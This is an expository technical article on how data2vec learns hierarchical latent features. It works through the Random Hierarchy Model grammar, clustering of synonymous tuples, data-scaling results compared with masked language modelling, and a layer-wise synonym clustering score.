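# How data2vec builds hidden features layer by layer, and what clustering of synonymous inputs shows about it

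## Masked prediction, data2vec and a language with known hidden structure

data2vec is a method for training neural networks on speech, images or text without human labels. Meta AI, the research arm of the company that owns Facebook, published it in January 2022. During training the network receives an input with some parts masked, and for each masked part it has to predict the internal activity that the complete input produces in a slightly older copy of the same network. Earlier methods had mostly asked for the missing word, sound or patch of pixels. Once trained, the network works as an encoder: it turns an input into lists of numbers, and other programs build on those numbers to transcribe speech, say, or to classify pictures.

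With ordinary data, it is hard to determine what each layer of an encoder represents and in what order simpler and more abstract features appear, because nobody has a complete list of the hidden causes behind a sentence or a photograph. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, avoided this problem by training data2vec on artificial languages whose rules they had drawn at random and therefore knew in full. They mainly studied how many examples such training needs, but they also measured, layer by layer, which parts of the hidden structure the trained network had learned.

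### Encoders, layers and representations

A text encoder starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer after another. In the Transformer, the network design that data2vec uses, each layer (or block) performs two operations. First, attention brings information from other positions into the vector at each position. Then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately. Each operation adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so a feature that first appears after layer 2 can still be present after layer 8.

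The vectors that leave a layer are that layer's representation of the input. A person can't interpret a vector by reading its 768 unlabeled numbers, but the distances between vectors are more informative. If two different inputs lead to nearly the same vectors after layer 3, then layer 3 has discarded most of what distinguishes them, and the later layers have little information left to tell them apart.

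Training sets the numbers inside the layers, and it needs a measure of error to do so. In supervised learning, this measure comes from human annotation, such as the label "dog" on a picture. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) contrasts this with self-supervised learning, where the training signal comes from the unlabelled data itself. In masked prediction, a well-known example, the network receives an input with part of it hidden and predicts something about the hidden part.

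The standard form of this idea for text goes back to *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which presented a Google encoder inspired by the fill-in-the-gap "cloze" exercise of the 1950s. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. In training, 15% of the tokens are selected at random. At each selected position, a classifier takes the last layer's vector and assigns a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces. The loss at that position is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true token. The exercise requires masking because the network's attention runs both to the left and to the right. Without masking, as Devlin and colleagues point out, a word could reach its own prediction indirectly through its neighbours, and the network could solve the task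 without learning anything.

Mask markers don't appear in the text the encoder processes after training, so BERT puts the marker on only 80% of the selected tokens. It replaces another 10% with random tokens and leaves the last 10% unchanged, but still makes a prediction for every selected token. data2vec uses the same masking scheme.

BERT is trained with masked language modelling (MLM), a token-level objective, which means that the model predicts raw input symbols. The next-word objective behind most chatbots is also token-level.

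### One training step in data2vec

Text comes with a vocabulary, but speech and images do not. Speech models therefore had to learn an inventory of basic sounds before they could predict missing ones, and image models predicted pixels or specially made visual tokens (Meta AI, 2022). *data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) was designed to use one objective for all three kinds of data. It combines BERT-style masking with an idea from earlier image methods, chiefly BYOL and DINO, in which a network learns to predict representations computed by a lagging copy of itself.

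data2vec uses two networks with the same architecture. Training improves the student, while the teacher is a lagging copy of the student that only supplies targets. In the example sentence "the river had burst its bank", the last word is selected for masking.

The student receives the sentence with a mask in place of "bank", runs it through all its layers, and outputs a predicted vector at the masked position. The teacher receives the whole sentence, "bank" included. At the same position one reads off the outputs of the teacher's top K layers, normalises each of them so that no layer dominates merely because its numbers are large, and takes the average:

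target at position i = (1/K) × (sum of the normalised outputs of the top K teacher layers at position i)

The loss then compares the student's vector with this target, at masked positions only. For text, Baevski and colleagues used a "smooth L1" loss. If r is the difference between a predicted and a target number, this loss is r²/(2β) when |r| ≤ β, for a constant β, and |r| − β/2 otherwise. The linear part keeps a few very wrong values from dominating the training step. The exact shape of the loss seems to matter little, since Korchinski and colleagues repeated their main runs with a plain squared loss and found that the amount of data needed grew in the same way.

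Gradient descent now adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the loss. The teacher's weights Δ do not follow the gradient. They move a small step towards the student's:

Δ ← τΔ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.999, each update mixes 99.9% of the teacher's old weights with 0.1% of the student's current weights, so the teacher is roughly an average of the student over the last thousand updates. For text, Baevski and colleagues started at that value and raised τ to 0.9999 over the first 100,000 updates, so that the teacher changed quickly while the student was still close to random and slowly once the student had learned something useful. After each update, the cycle repeats with the next batch of sentences.

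Korchinski and colleagues followed the text recipe with a network that is shallower and wider than the original, and with a much faster teacher.

| Setting | Original text model (2022) | Model for the artificial language (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 8 |
| Numbers per vector | 768 | 2,048 |
| Share of positions masked | 15% | 15% |
| Teacher layers in the target (K) | 10 | 4 |
| Teacher decay τ | 0.999, rising to 0.9999 | 0.99 throughout |
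| Updates | 1,000,000 | 262,144 |

In the model for the artificial language, the target is the average of the teacher's layers 5 to 8, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's weights over only about the last hundred updates.

data2vec differs from BERT in what it predicts. BERT predicts the masked token itself, so the target for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers and in one about savings. In data2vec, the target is the teacher's vector at that position, which differs between the two sentences because it has passed through attention over the whole sentence. BERT's targets also stay fixed throughout training, while data2vec's change because the teacher is nearly random at first and later learns some structure.

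A network trained to match its own output can collapse, which means that student and teacher produce the same constant vector for every input. The loss is then zero, but the encoder is useless. Baevski and colleagues saw this happen when the learning rate was too high or τ was too low, and more often in speech, where neighbouring moments of sound are very similar. They guarded against it mainly by normalising the targets and updating the teacher slowly. For text and images, they found that the slow updates were enough.

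Data2vec also tested whether two unusual features of its target improve results, namely that the teacher receives the full input and that the target averages several layers. Speech and image encoders were worse when the teacher could attend to only part of the input, and best when it could attend to all of it. Averaging several layers worked better than using the top layer alone, clearly so for speech and text and slightly for images. The reason for trying the average was that in wav2vec 2.0, an earlier speech encoder, the top layers had been less useful for later tasks than the middle ones.

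The benefit of predicting representations on natural data depends on the kind of data. After fine-tuning on only ten minutes of transcribed speech, the smaller data2vec model had a word error rate of 12.3%, against 15.6% for wav2vec 2.0. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, it averaged 82.7 points, against 82.5 for RoBERTa, a reworked BERT that the same team retrained under similar conditions. These scores show little advantage on ordinary text from predicting representations instead of words. *Efficient Self-supervised Learning with Contextualized Target Representations for Vision, Speech and Language* (Baevski, Babu and colleagues, 2022) introduced data2vec 2.0, which kept the objective and made training roughly two and a half to four times faster, mainly by not encoding the masked parts and by reusing each target for several masked versions of the same input.

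### Why use an artificial language?

Benchmark scores show that an encoder is useful, but not what a particular layer represents. To study a layer, a researcher can label many sentences for some property, such as the part of speech of each word, and check whether that property can be predicted from the layer's vectors. But this only tests for properties the researcher chose, and the network may have organised its input by properties that no linguist has named. A researcher can also replace a word with a synonym and check whether the vectors change. But replacing "big" with "large" also changes the sentence's rhythm, the frequency of its words and sometimes its meaning ("big sister" does not mean "large sister"). A change in the vectors could therefore mean either that the layer does not represent synonyms alike or that it represents a real difference between the sentences.

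Synthetic data remove both problems, because whoever writes the generating process has the complete list of hidden variables. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, argue that such ground truth lets researchers check and improve their tools for looking inside networks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines five scores that researchers use to rate sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into many separate features. Researchers can compare a score with the true quality of the features only in a synthetic model. Two of the five scores could not be tested this way, because one needs real text and the other needs a real language model.

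An artificial language is less realistic than natural data, so we can learn about natural data from it only as far as the two share the relevant structure. Natural data have more than one kind of structure. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson distinguish compositional hierarchies, which relate wholes to parts (a face has eyes and a mouth), from taxonomic ones, which relate classes to subclasses (a sparrow is a bird). Grammars model compositional hierarchies, so results from a grammar about data2vec's layers are evidence about how the network assembles parts into wholes, not about how it sorts things into classes.

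### The Random Hierarchy Model

Korchinski and colleagues used the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), a language from *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* by Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023). The RHM is a simple context-free grammar, meaning a set of rules that expand a symbol into a string of other symbols regardless of its neighbours. Cagnetta and colleagues used labelled strings to train networks to predict the class, which was the top symbol from which each string was expanded. Korchinski and colleagues gave data2vec only the strings, without class labels.

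The top symbol, called the root, expands into the visible string in L steps. Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols. Every symbol above the bottom level can expand in m equally likely ways, each producing a tuple of exactly s neighbouring symbols one level down. The tree therefore always has the same form, and every string has length s^L. The network receives only the bottom row, and all the symbols above it are latents.

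To make the rules for each level, one draws v × m different tuples at random from the v^s possible ones and randomly assigns m to each of the v parent symbols. No tuple has two parents, so the language is unambiguous, and anyone who has the rules can recover a string's latents with certainty. Tuples that share a parent are synonyms, and because they are grouped at random, nothing in their appearance connects them.

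The grammar uses a fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of the possible tuples. This fraction must be below 1 for a model to learn anything about the hidden structure from unlabelled data. If every tuple were legal, every string would be equally likely, and the visible part of a string would carry no information about the masked part.

### A small grammar, worked through

In an example with s = 2, v = 3, m = 2 and L = 2, the root is r1, r2 or r3, each symbol below it is A, B or C, and each visible token is 0, 1 or 2.

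| Parent | First expansion | Second expansion |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | AB | AC |
| r2 | BA | BC |
| r3 | CC | BB |
| A | 00 | 12 |
| B | 01 | 20 |
| C | 11 | 22 |

To generate a string, we draw a root, such as r1, and choose one of its two expansions, such as AB. If we then expand A to 12 and B to 20, the visible string is 1220.

Recovering the hidden symbols from the tokens is just as mechanical. The string 1220 splits into the pairs 12 and 20. Only A produces 12 and only B produces 20, so the level above is AB, which only r1 produces. The middle two tokens, 22, match an expansion of C, but the match is irrelevant because the tree has a fixed form that puts them in different pairs.

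The rules for A, B and C use six of the nine possible pairs of visible tokens, each once: 00, 12, 01, 20, 11 and 22. The pairs 02, 10 and 21 never occur as tuples. One level up, AB, AC, BA, BC, CC and BB each have one parent, and AA, CA and CB never occur. So f is 2/3. Such a grammar, with v root symbols and strings of length d, can produce v × m^((d−1)/(s−1)) different strings, according to a formula in Cagnetta and colleagues. Here that is 3 × 2³ = 24 of the 81 conceivable strings of four tokens.

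The pairs 00 and 12 are synonyms because A produces both, but they share no token at either position. No single token identifies the parent. A pair that begins with 0 may come from A or B, with 1 from A or C, and with 2 from B or C, and the second token also leaves two candidates. An encoder therefore has to combine the two tokens to identify the latent. One level up, AB and AC are synonyms because r1 produces both.

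### How to number the levels

Level 0 is the visible string and level L is the root of the tree, as in Korchinski and colleagues. Cagnetta and colleagues start at 1, so their number for each level is one higher.

| Row of the small grammar | Level | Level in the 2023 numbering | Symbols per string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| r1, r2, r3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

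The numbering matters most for the synonym swap. A synonym swap at level ℓ keeps every latent at level ℓ and above, and re-expands each level-ℓ latent down to the tokens with newly drawn rules. A swap at level 1 on 1220 keeps A and B and yields 1220, 1201, 0020 or 0001 with equal probability. A swap at level 2 keeps only r1, so it can yield those four strings and also, when r1 expands to AC, 1211, 1222, 0011 and 0022. The clustering score is based on how far such swaps move a layer's vectors compared with replacing the whole string with an unrelated one.

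The index ℓ thus refers to the parent, which stays the same, while the exchanged tuples are one level lower, at ℓ − 1. Korchinski and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They refer to synonymous level-ℓ tuples in one place and level-(ℓ−1) tuples in another, and the two versions of their paper describe the swap differently. The cause may be the older numbering, in which Cagnetta and colleagues call the visible pairs "level-1" tuples. Exchanging level-1 tuples in that numbering is the same operation as a synonym swap at level 1 as defined above.

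### From the small grammar to the experiments

Korchinski and colleagues examined the layers of data2vec on a larger language of the same kind, with v = 16, s = 2, L = 4 and m = 6. Each string has 16 tokens, and above them are eight latents at level 1, four at level 2, two at level 3 and the root. At each level the grammar uses 96 of the 256 possible pairs. By the formula above, it can produce about 7.5 trillion different strings, far more than training could cover, so the network can't succeed by memorizing whole strings. The language is still much more regular than English. As Korchinski and colleagues note, it lacks trees of varying shape, recursive rules and context-dependent rules.

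In a data2vec step on the string 1220 with the second token masked, the student receives 1, a mask, 2 and 0. Under a token-level objective, it would have to predict the token 2. Under data2vec, it has to predict the average of the vectors that the teacher's top layers form at that position when the teacher receives 1220 in full. Once the teacher has begun to represent the parent A, this average can carry traces of A as well as of the token. In this case, the visible tokens determine the masked one. The pair 20 comes from B, and a pair that begins with 1 comes from A or C. The root rules allow AB but not CB, so the first pair comes from A and the masked token has to be 2. Replacing 20 with 01 leaves the reasoning unchanged, because 01 also comes from B. Synonyms support the same predictions about their surroundings, which allows a network to discover them from strings alone.

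## How data2vec can discover synonyms and build one level on another

In the small grammar, the only evidence that the tokens 00 and 12 come from the same parent is in the tokens around them. The same neighbors occur with the same frequencies next to 00 and next to 12, if the sample is large enough. Korchinski and colleagues built their explanation of data2vec on this regularity. They proved that a simple clustering algorithm can use it to recover the hidden tree one level at a time. They also argued, without a full proof, that data2vec does much the same thing when it predicts its own representations.

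### Why synonyms share a context vector

A context vector lists the probability of each possible value of a nearby symbol, given a tuple. In the small grammar, let the tuple be the left-hand pair of tokens and the nearby symbol be the first token of the right-hand pair. Suppose the left-hand pair is 00, which only A produces. A stands on the left only under r1, which expands to AB or AC with equal probability, so the right-hand parent is equally likely to be B or C. B produces 01 or 20, and C produces 11 or 22. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 1/2. The left-hand pair 12 gives the same probabilities, because it also comes from A.

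| Left-hand pair | Its parent | Possible right-hand parents | Next token is 0 | Next token is 1 | Next token is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 or 12 | A | B, C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 01 or 20 | B | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 or 22 | C | C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The same holds at every level of every grammar of this kind. Each tuple has only one possible parent, and the parent's expansion is drawn at random from m options, independently of the other branches of the tree. Given the parent, the rest of the string therefore doesn't depend on which expansion was used, so a symbol in a neighbouring branch has the same probabilities for all m expansions.

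The nearby symbol has to come from another branch. Tokens inside a pair constrain each other, but they only show which pairs are legal, and a learner has to memorise that list because the rules are random. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) estimate that this takes about v × m strings, one for each legal tuple. They also compare grouping tuples by context to word2vec, a 2013 method that learns word vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. In the RHM, the same idea applies again at each level, to groups of words and then to groups of groups.

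Synonyms always share a context vector, but two different parents could also share one by chance, and then no amount of text would let this method separate them. When every possible tuple is legal (f = 1), all parents have the same context vector. In the small grammar, the three parents' vectors are distinct. The straight-line distance is about 0.20 between the vectors of A and B, and about 0.41 between those of B and C.

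### Clustering one level at a time

The algorithm that Korchinski and colleagues analysed, iterative latent clustering, starts from the visible strings and repeats four steps:

1. For each distinct tuple, find the strings that contain it at a given place and count which symbols occur in the neighbouring branch. Dividing by the number of occurrences gives an estimated context vector.
2. Sort these estimated vectors into v clusters, so that tuples with nearly equal vectors end up together.
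3. Give each cluster an arbitrary label and replace every tuple in the data with the label of its cluster. The strings are now s times shorter.
4. Start again from step 1 with the shortened strings, using the labels as the new symbols.

In the small grammar, the first round should put 00 and 12 in one cluster, 01 and 20 in another, and 11 and 22 in a third. If we label the clusters P, Q and R, the string 1220 becomes PQ, where P is another name for A. The algorithm can't recover the original names, but this doesn't matter because the next round depends only on which symbols are the same and which are different.

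The algorithm stops one level below the root. PQ and PR are synonyms, since r1 produces both, but each fills the whole string, so there is no neighbouring branch to count. Unlabelled strings contain no information about which top-level pairs share a root. A learner that has recovered all the lower levels can learn this from about v × m labelled examples.

Unlike data2vec, the algorithm also receives the boundaries of each tuple and the number of clusters to form. A Transformer receives 16 tokens with their positions and has to learn from the data which tokens belong together.

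### How many strings the algorithm needs

With unlimited data, synonyms would have exactly equal vectors, so clustering them would be trivial. In a finite sample, the estimated vectors scatter around the true ones. The typical error of an estimate from N occurrences is √((1 − q)/N), where q is the sum of the squared probabilities in the true vector. For 00 this is about 0.79/√N. About one string in six begins with 00, so a sample of 24 strings contains roughly four occurrences, and the error is about 0.40. That is twice the distance between the vectors of A and B, so the algorithm couldn't reliably distinguish pairs that come from A and pairs that come from B. With 600 strings there are about 100 occurrences, and the error falls to 0.08.

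The general calculation has the same form. A sample of P strings contains each of the v × m legal tuples about P/(vm) times, so the error is about √(vm/P). In a typical random grammar, the context vectors of two different parents are about √(1 − f)/m apart. For the error to be smaller than this distance, P has to be of the order

v × m³/(1 − f).

For the language in the data2vec experiments, 1/(1 − f) is 1.6, and Korchinski and colleagues usually leave it out and write v·m³.

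The distance shrinks as m grows because a context vector is an average. A parent has about m possible siblings, and each sibling has m expansions, so the vector averages over about m² random outcomes. Averaging over more outcomes brings the vector closer to the overall frequencies of the symbols, leaving a deviation of order 1/√(m²), or 1/m.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) estimated this signal in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, a study of next-token prediction. They calculated that the correlation between two tokens in an RHM string becomes m times weaker with each additional level up to their nearest common ancestor. Sampling noise does not weaken with distance, so in a finite sample the measured correlations follow the true ones up to some distance and then flatten at the noise level. The long-range structure is still present in the strings, but a learner with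 too few strings can't detect it.

The number of strings a learner needs depends on what it predicts. Suppose it has recovered level 2 and must group pairs of level-2 symbols into level-3 parents. If it predicts a neighbouring level-2 symbol, the problem is statistically the same as the one it solved for visible tokens, because the random rules have the same form at every level. If it predicts a visible token instead, two further random expansions lie between that token and the neighbouring level-2 symbol. Each expansion multiplies the number of outcomes in the average by m, and so multiplies the number of strings needed by m. A learner that predicts visible tokens therefore needs on the order of v·m^(L+1) strings to reach the highest recoverable level, L − 1.

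With v = 16, m = 6 and L = 4, the two kinds of target compare as follows.

| Level to recover | Tuples to cluster | Predicting latents of the same level as the tuples | Predicting visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs of tokens | v·m³ = 3,456 | v·m³ = 3,456 |
| 2 | Pairs of level-1 latents | v·m³ = 3,456 | v·m⁴ = 20,736 |
| 3 | Pairs of level-2 latents | v·m³ = 3,456 | v·m⁵ = 124,416 |

These numbers are not exact counts, because each must be multiplied by an unknown constant, which may differ between the two columns. The formulas predict how the need for data grows when m or L changes. In a language with ten levels and the same v and m, v·m³ would still be 3,456, while v·m^(L+1) would be about 5.8 billion.

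Favero and colleagues tested the token-level formula on diffusion models, which generate data by learning to undo random corruption. They trained the models on RHM strings and checked which of the grammar's rules the generated strings followed. The models learned the lowest-level rules first, and the number of strings needed to learn the highest-level rules grew as m^(L+1). For grammars with L = 2, they also used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group tuples by their correlations with a visible token. The number of strings k-means needed grew with m in the same way as the number the network needed. When they used correlations with a whole visible tuple instead of a single token, the two numbers were also close in size. This makes it plausible that a trained network and a clustering algorithm use the same statistical signal, at least when the targets are tokens.

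### What the theorem guarantees

For iterative latent clustering, Korchinski and colleagues turned the noise estimate into a theorem. There is a constant C such that the algorithm recovers every level below the root with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

P ≥ C × [vm + vm³/(1 − f)] × log(Lvm/δ).

The term vm ensures that every tuple occurs often enough to be counted, and the term with m³ ensures that the estimated vectors are accurate enough. The depth L appears only inside the logarithm, so adding levels requires almost no extra strings.

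The proof shows that, with this many strings, all the estimated vectors at all levels are probably close to their true values at the same time. If they are, the algorithm makes no mistakes at the first level. The shortened strings are then exactly right, so it makes no mistakes at the next level either. Errors therefore don't build up from one level to the next, and the algorithm can use the same strings in every round.

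The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that all tuples in the grammar are roughly equally common and the context vectors of different parents are at least a constant times √(1 − f)/m apart. The second is that the clustering step finds the correct groups whenever every estimate lies within an eighth of the smallest distance between parents. Large random grammars typically have balanced frequencies. The distance condition has weaker support, because it relies on the expectation that independently drawn rules give context vectors pointing in unrelated directions. An unlucky draw can violate it.

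Korchinski and colleagues also built a neural version of the algorithm, called stacked latent clustering. It has one module for each level below the root, and each module contains a predictor, which estimates the neighbouring symbols, and a clusterer, which gives similar predictions the same label for the next module. Gradient descent trains the whole stack. The amount of data it needed grew as v·m³ and did not change noticeably between L = 3 and L = 7. Each module started to cluster only after the module below it had, because it could not predict the neighbouring symbols well before then. The stack learned the grammar even when no error signal passed between modules.

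### How the argument carries over to data2vec

data2vec has no clustering step and no separate module for each level. Korchinski and colleagues connect its training to the clustering algorithm through two assumptions, A1 and A2.

According to A1, the target carries the latents that the encoder has already learned. If the encoder represents levels 1 to ℓ in a form that a linear formula can read, then the target at position i has the form

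target = F(visible input) + B₀·e(token at i) + B₁·e(level-1 latent above i) + … + B_ℓ·e(level-ℓ latent above i) + remainder.

Here e(·) turns a symbol into a list of v numbers, with a 1 in that symbol's position and 0s elsewhere. Each B is a nonzero matrix, so every learned latent has some effect on the target. F contains whatever the student can compute directly from the visible tokens, and the argument ignores the remainder. A1 is plausible because a Transformer's layers add to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so a latent learned early can persist into the layers that the target averages. Korchinski and colleagues also tested A1 with a linear probe on the teacher's target.

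A2 states that gradient descent learns any feature of the visible input whose correlation with the target rises above the sampling noise. Favero and colleagues supported a simple case of this by showing that, in a linear network that predicts a token from a neighbouring tuple, one step of gradient descent aligns the weights with the measured correlations between tuples and tokens. Synonyms have the same true correlations, so with enough data the network treats them alike. The calculation covers only one step of a linear network at the lowest level, whereas A2 extends the idea to an eight-layer Transformer and to all levels.

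Learning also depends on which correlations a network can use. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict only the last token of RHM strings. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, improved at the rate that corresponds to v·m^(L+1). Transformers improved at the slower rate that corresponds to v·m^(2L−1), apparently because they did not reuse a rule learned near the last token at more distant positions. This probably matters less for data2vec, because its masks cover all positions in turn, so every tuple is sometimes close to a masked token.

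### The phases of learning

To simplify the argument, Korchinski and colleagues treat training as a series of phases. The teacher stays fixed during each phase and is updated between phases with what the student has learned.

In phase 0, the teacher's weights are still random, but its layers pass the token's own vector upwards, so the target contains a trace of the masked token. Under a squared loss, the student's best prediction is the average target over all complete strings that fit the visible tokens. Averaging many e(token) lists gives a list of probabilities, so the part of the best prediction that matches this trace is B₀ multiplied by the probabilities of the masked token given its surroundings.

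Suppose the third token of the string 1220 is masked, and consider only the left-hand pair's contribution. The pair 12 gives the probabilities (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which is the context vector of A. If the pair were 00, the student would have to produce the same vector. Phase 0 is therefore the familiar problem of predicting masked tokens, and the first level needs about v·m³ strings. By A2, the student learns the signal and begins to represent 00 and 12 alike, so their parent A can be read from the student's vectors.

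After the update, the teacher also represents A, B and C, and by A1 the target now contains a trace of the level-1 latent above the masked token. The student already has the level-1 latents in the visible part of the string, so it can predict one level-1 latent from a neighbouring pair of them. This is the same problem as in phase 0, one level higher. Solving it again takes about v·m³ strings and makes level 2 readable.

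In the 16-token language of the experiments, with the first token masked, the argument runs through three phases.

| Phase | New part of the target | Neighbouring pair that helps predict it | Level that becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Token 1 | Tokens 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 | Level-1 latent above tokens 1–2 | Level-1 latents above tokens 5–6 and 7–8 | 2 |
| 2 | Level-2 latent above tokens 1–4 | Level-2 latents above tokens 9–12 and 13–16 | 3 |

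The process then ends, because the two level-3 latents cover the whole string and no neighbouring pair remains. A deeper language would need more phases, and so perhaps more training time, but the student could use the same strings in every phase.

Real training has no separate phases. The teacher changes slightly after every update, and the student may start learning one level before it has finished the one below. The argument covers the order in which levels are learned, but not which of the encoder's eight layers each latent first appears in. Korchinski and colleagues examined that separately by measuring how synonym swaps affect each layer.

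### Why the loop need not collapse

Since the student learns from a teacher built from its own weights, the two could collapse to a constant output. The phase argument suggests why training can avoid this. The first targets vary because even a random teacher gives different outputs for different masked tokens. As long as the teacher changes slowly, a student that ignores its input has a higher loss than one that uses the context. By the time the teacher has changed substantially, the student has learned something about the grammar, and the new targets also contain that information.

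This doesn't prove that collapse can't happen, because A1 already assumes that the matrices B are not zero, which means that the targets still vary with the hidden symbols. One variant of the stacked network did collapse. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the slow teacher and let the clustering loss change the predictors, the predictors converged on trivial outputs, which are easy to cluster. Stopping the clustering loss from changing the predictors prevented the collapse.

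On natural text, a slow teacher has also failed to prevent collapse. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained a text encoder, closely resembling data2vec, on 100,000 English sentences from the web. The student predicted the teacher's vectors for masked spans of one to five tokens with a squared loss, and the teacher kept 99.6% of its old weights at each update. The encoder's vectors for different inputs became more and more alike and were of little use for later tasks. The same pattern appeared in five runs with different samples of sentences.

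Dinh and Vo attribute the failure to the many ways a gap in a sentence can be filled. Under a squared loss, the best prediction is an average over all of them, which may not correspond to any sensible completion. The encoder can then reduce its loss by giving the different completions similar vectors, which destroys information. Masked tokens are often uncertain in the RHM too, so the same pressure exists there. But in the RHM the average is useful, because it is a context vector and so helps to identify the parent.

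The original data2vec also learned useful representations from ordinary text, so predicting representations does not always fail on language. Unlike Dinh and Vo's design, it averages the outputs of several teacher layers, mostly masks single tokens, and has no separate six-layer network for the predictions. Dinh and Vo also chose a learning-rate schedule to make the collapse slow enough to observe. The loop's stability therefore seems to depend on such details as well as on the slow teacher.

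### Testing the prediction

The guarantee for the clustering algorithm is proven, but the claim about data2vec depends on A1, A2 and the simplified phases. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network trained by gradient descent can learn the grammar from roughly m^L labelled strings. Their network matches the shape of the tree, and they train it one layer at a time with the root as the label. Korchinski and colleagues have no comparable theorem for a Transformer that predicts its own representations, so the case for data2vec rests on experiments.

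In their main test, they trained data2vec on unlabelled strings, froze the encoder and averaged its last-layer vectors over all 16 positions. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the root from this average. The root depends on the top-level pair, which depends on everything below it, so the probe can succeed only if the encoder has made the lower levels usable.

The encoder needed more strings before the probe became accurate when there were more rules per symbol. When Korchinski and colleagues divided the number of strings by v·m³, the accuracy curves for different values of m fell onto a single curve. They also fitted a power of m to the number of strings at which accuracy reached 50%. The exponent was 2.8, with an uncertainty of +0.3 and −0.4 (two standard deviations). This range includes the predicted 3 but excludes the 5 expected of a token-level objective with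 L = 4 and the 4 expected of a network that learns the root from labels alone.

For comparison, they trained the same Transformer on the same kind of strings with masked language modelling, for m from 3 to 7. This time the curves coincided when the number of strings was divided by v·m⁵, as the token-level formula predicts. The baseline has only one run for each value of m, but the two predictions are far apart, since m³ grows about 13-fold between m = 3 and m = 7, while m⁵ grows about 69-fold.

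These runs can't show how many times fewer strings data2vec needs at a given m. Every step used new strings, about 134 million over a full run, so the number of strings was tied to the number of updates. An objective that is slower to optimise would therefore also appear to need more data. To avoid this problem, Korchinski and colleagues compare how the number of strings needed grows under the two objectives, rather than the absolute numbers.

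Another set of data2vec runs separated the effect of data from that of training time by showing the network a fixed collection of strings repeatedly. The v·m³ scaling still held when averaged over three runs. This is stronger evidence that the limit comes from the number of different strings, although the masked-language-modelling baseline has no matching runs with a fixed dataset. The runs with a plain squared loss also gave the same scaling, which links the experiments more closely to the phase argument, because the averages in that argument are exact only for that loss.

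All the data2vec runs used v = 16 and L = 4, so they test the power of m but not the factor v or the claim that depth hardly matters. The direct evidence on depth comes from the stacked network, which has a separate module for each level. For data2vec itself, the evidence is that m³ fits the results for a four-level language and m⁵ does not.

Korchinski and colleagues suggest a similar comparison on natural language, training data2vec and a next-token model of the same architecture on increasing amounts of text. They expect a large difference when data are scarce, and expect both models to eventually learn the same latent representations when data are plentiful. That would be consistent with data2vec and RoBERTa scoring nearly the same on GLUE, since both had trained on a lot of text.

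## How the synonym clustering score is computed

If data2vec groups synonyms as the phase argument predicts, its layers should give synonymous inputs nearly the same vectors. Korchinski and colleagues tested this with the synonym clustering score C_ℓ, which compares how much a layer's vectors change under synonym swaps at level ℓ with how much they change under generic swaps, which replace the whole string. If a layer represents the level-ℓ latents and nothing below them, its vectors should change under the generic swap but not under the synonym swap.

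### The measurement step by step

For one layer and one level ℓ, the procedure is probably as follows:

1. Draw a string from the grammar, run it through the encoder and record the layer's vectors.
2. Make a synonym swap at level ℓ, run the new string through the encoder and measure how far the layer's vectors have moved.
3. Make a generic swap, which means taking an unrelated string from the same grammar, and measure how far its vectors lie from the original ones.
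4. Repeat this for many strings and average the two kinds of movement separately.
5. Divide the average movement under synonym swaps by the average movement under generic swaps, and subtract the result from 1.

The division is necessary because distances between vectors have no natural unit. If one layer's values are ten times larger than another's, both swaps move its vectors ten times as far, and the division cancels that factor. If the encoder has collapsed to a constant output, both averages are zero and the score is undefined.

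In the small grammar, a level-1 swap on the string 1220 has four equally likely results. With distances made up for illustration, the layer might move like this:

| String after the swap | Pairs that changed | Distance from the vectors of 1220 |
|---|---|---|
| 1220 | none | 0 |
| 1201 | right | 0.7 |
| 0020 | left | 0.7 |
| 0001 | both | 1.0 |

The average distance to the synonyms is 0.6. Suppose also that every unrelated string, such as 0100 or 1122, lies at a distance of 2.0. The score is then 1 − 0.6/2.0 = 0.7. A real measurement would also average over many starting strings.

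### The formula

Korchinski and colleagues describe the two swaps, but they print no formula for the score and do not state which distance they used. They explain only that a positive score means that the encoder maps synonyms closer together than non-synonyms. The closest printed definition is the synonymic sensitivity of Cagnetta and colleagues:

S_{k,ℓ} = ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(P_ℓ x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²⟩

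Here f_k(x) is layer k's list of activations for the string x, P_ℓ x is the same string after a synonym swap, and y is another string from the grammar. The double bars with the exponent 2 denote the squared straight-line distance between two lists, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The angle brackets denote averages over strings and swaps. Despite the older numbering of the levels, ℓ refers to the same swap here as in C_ℓ.

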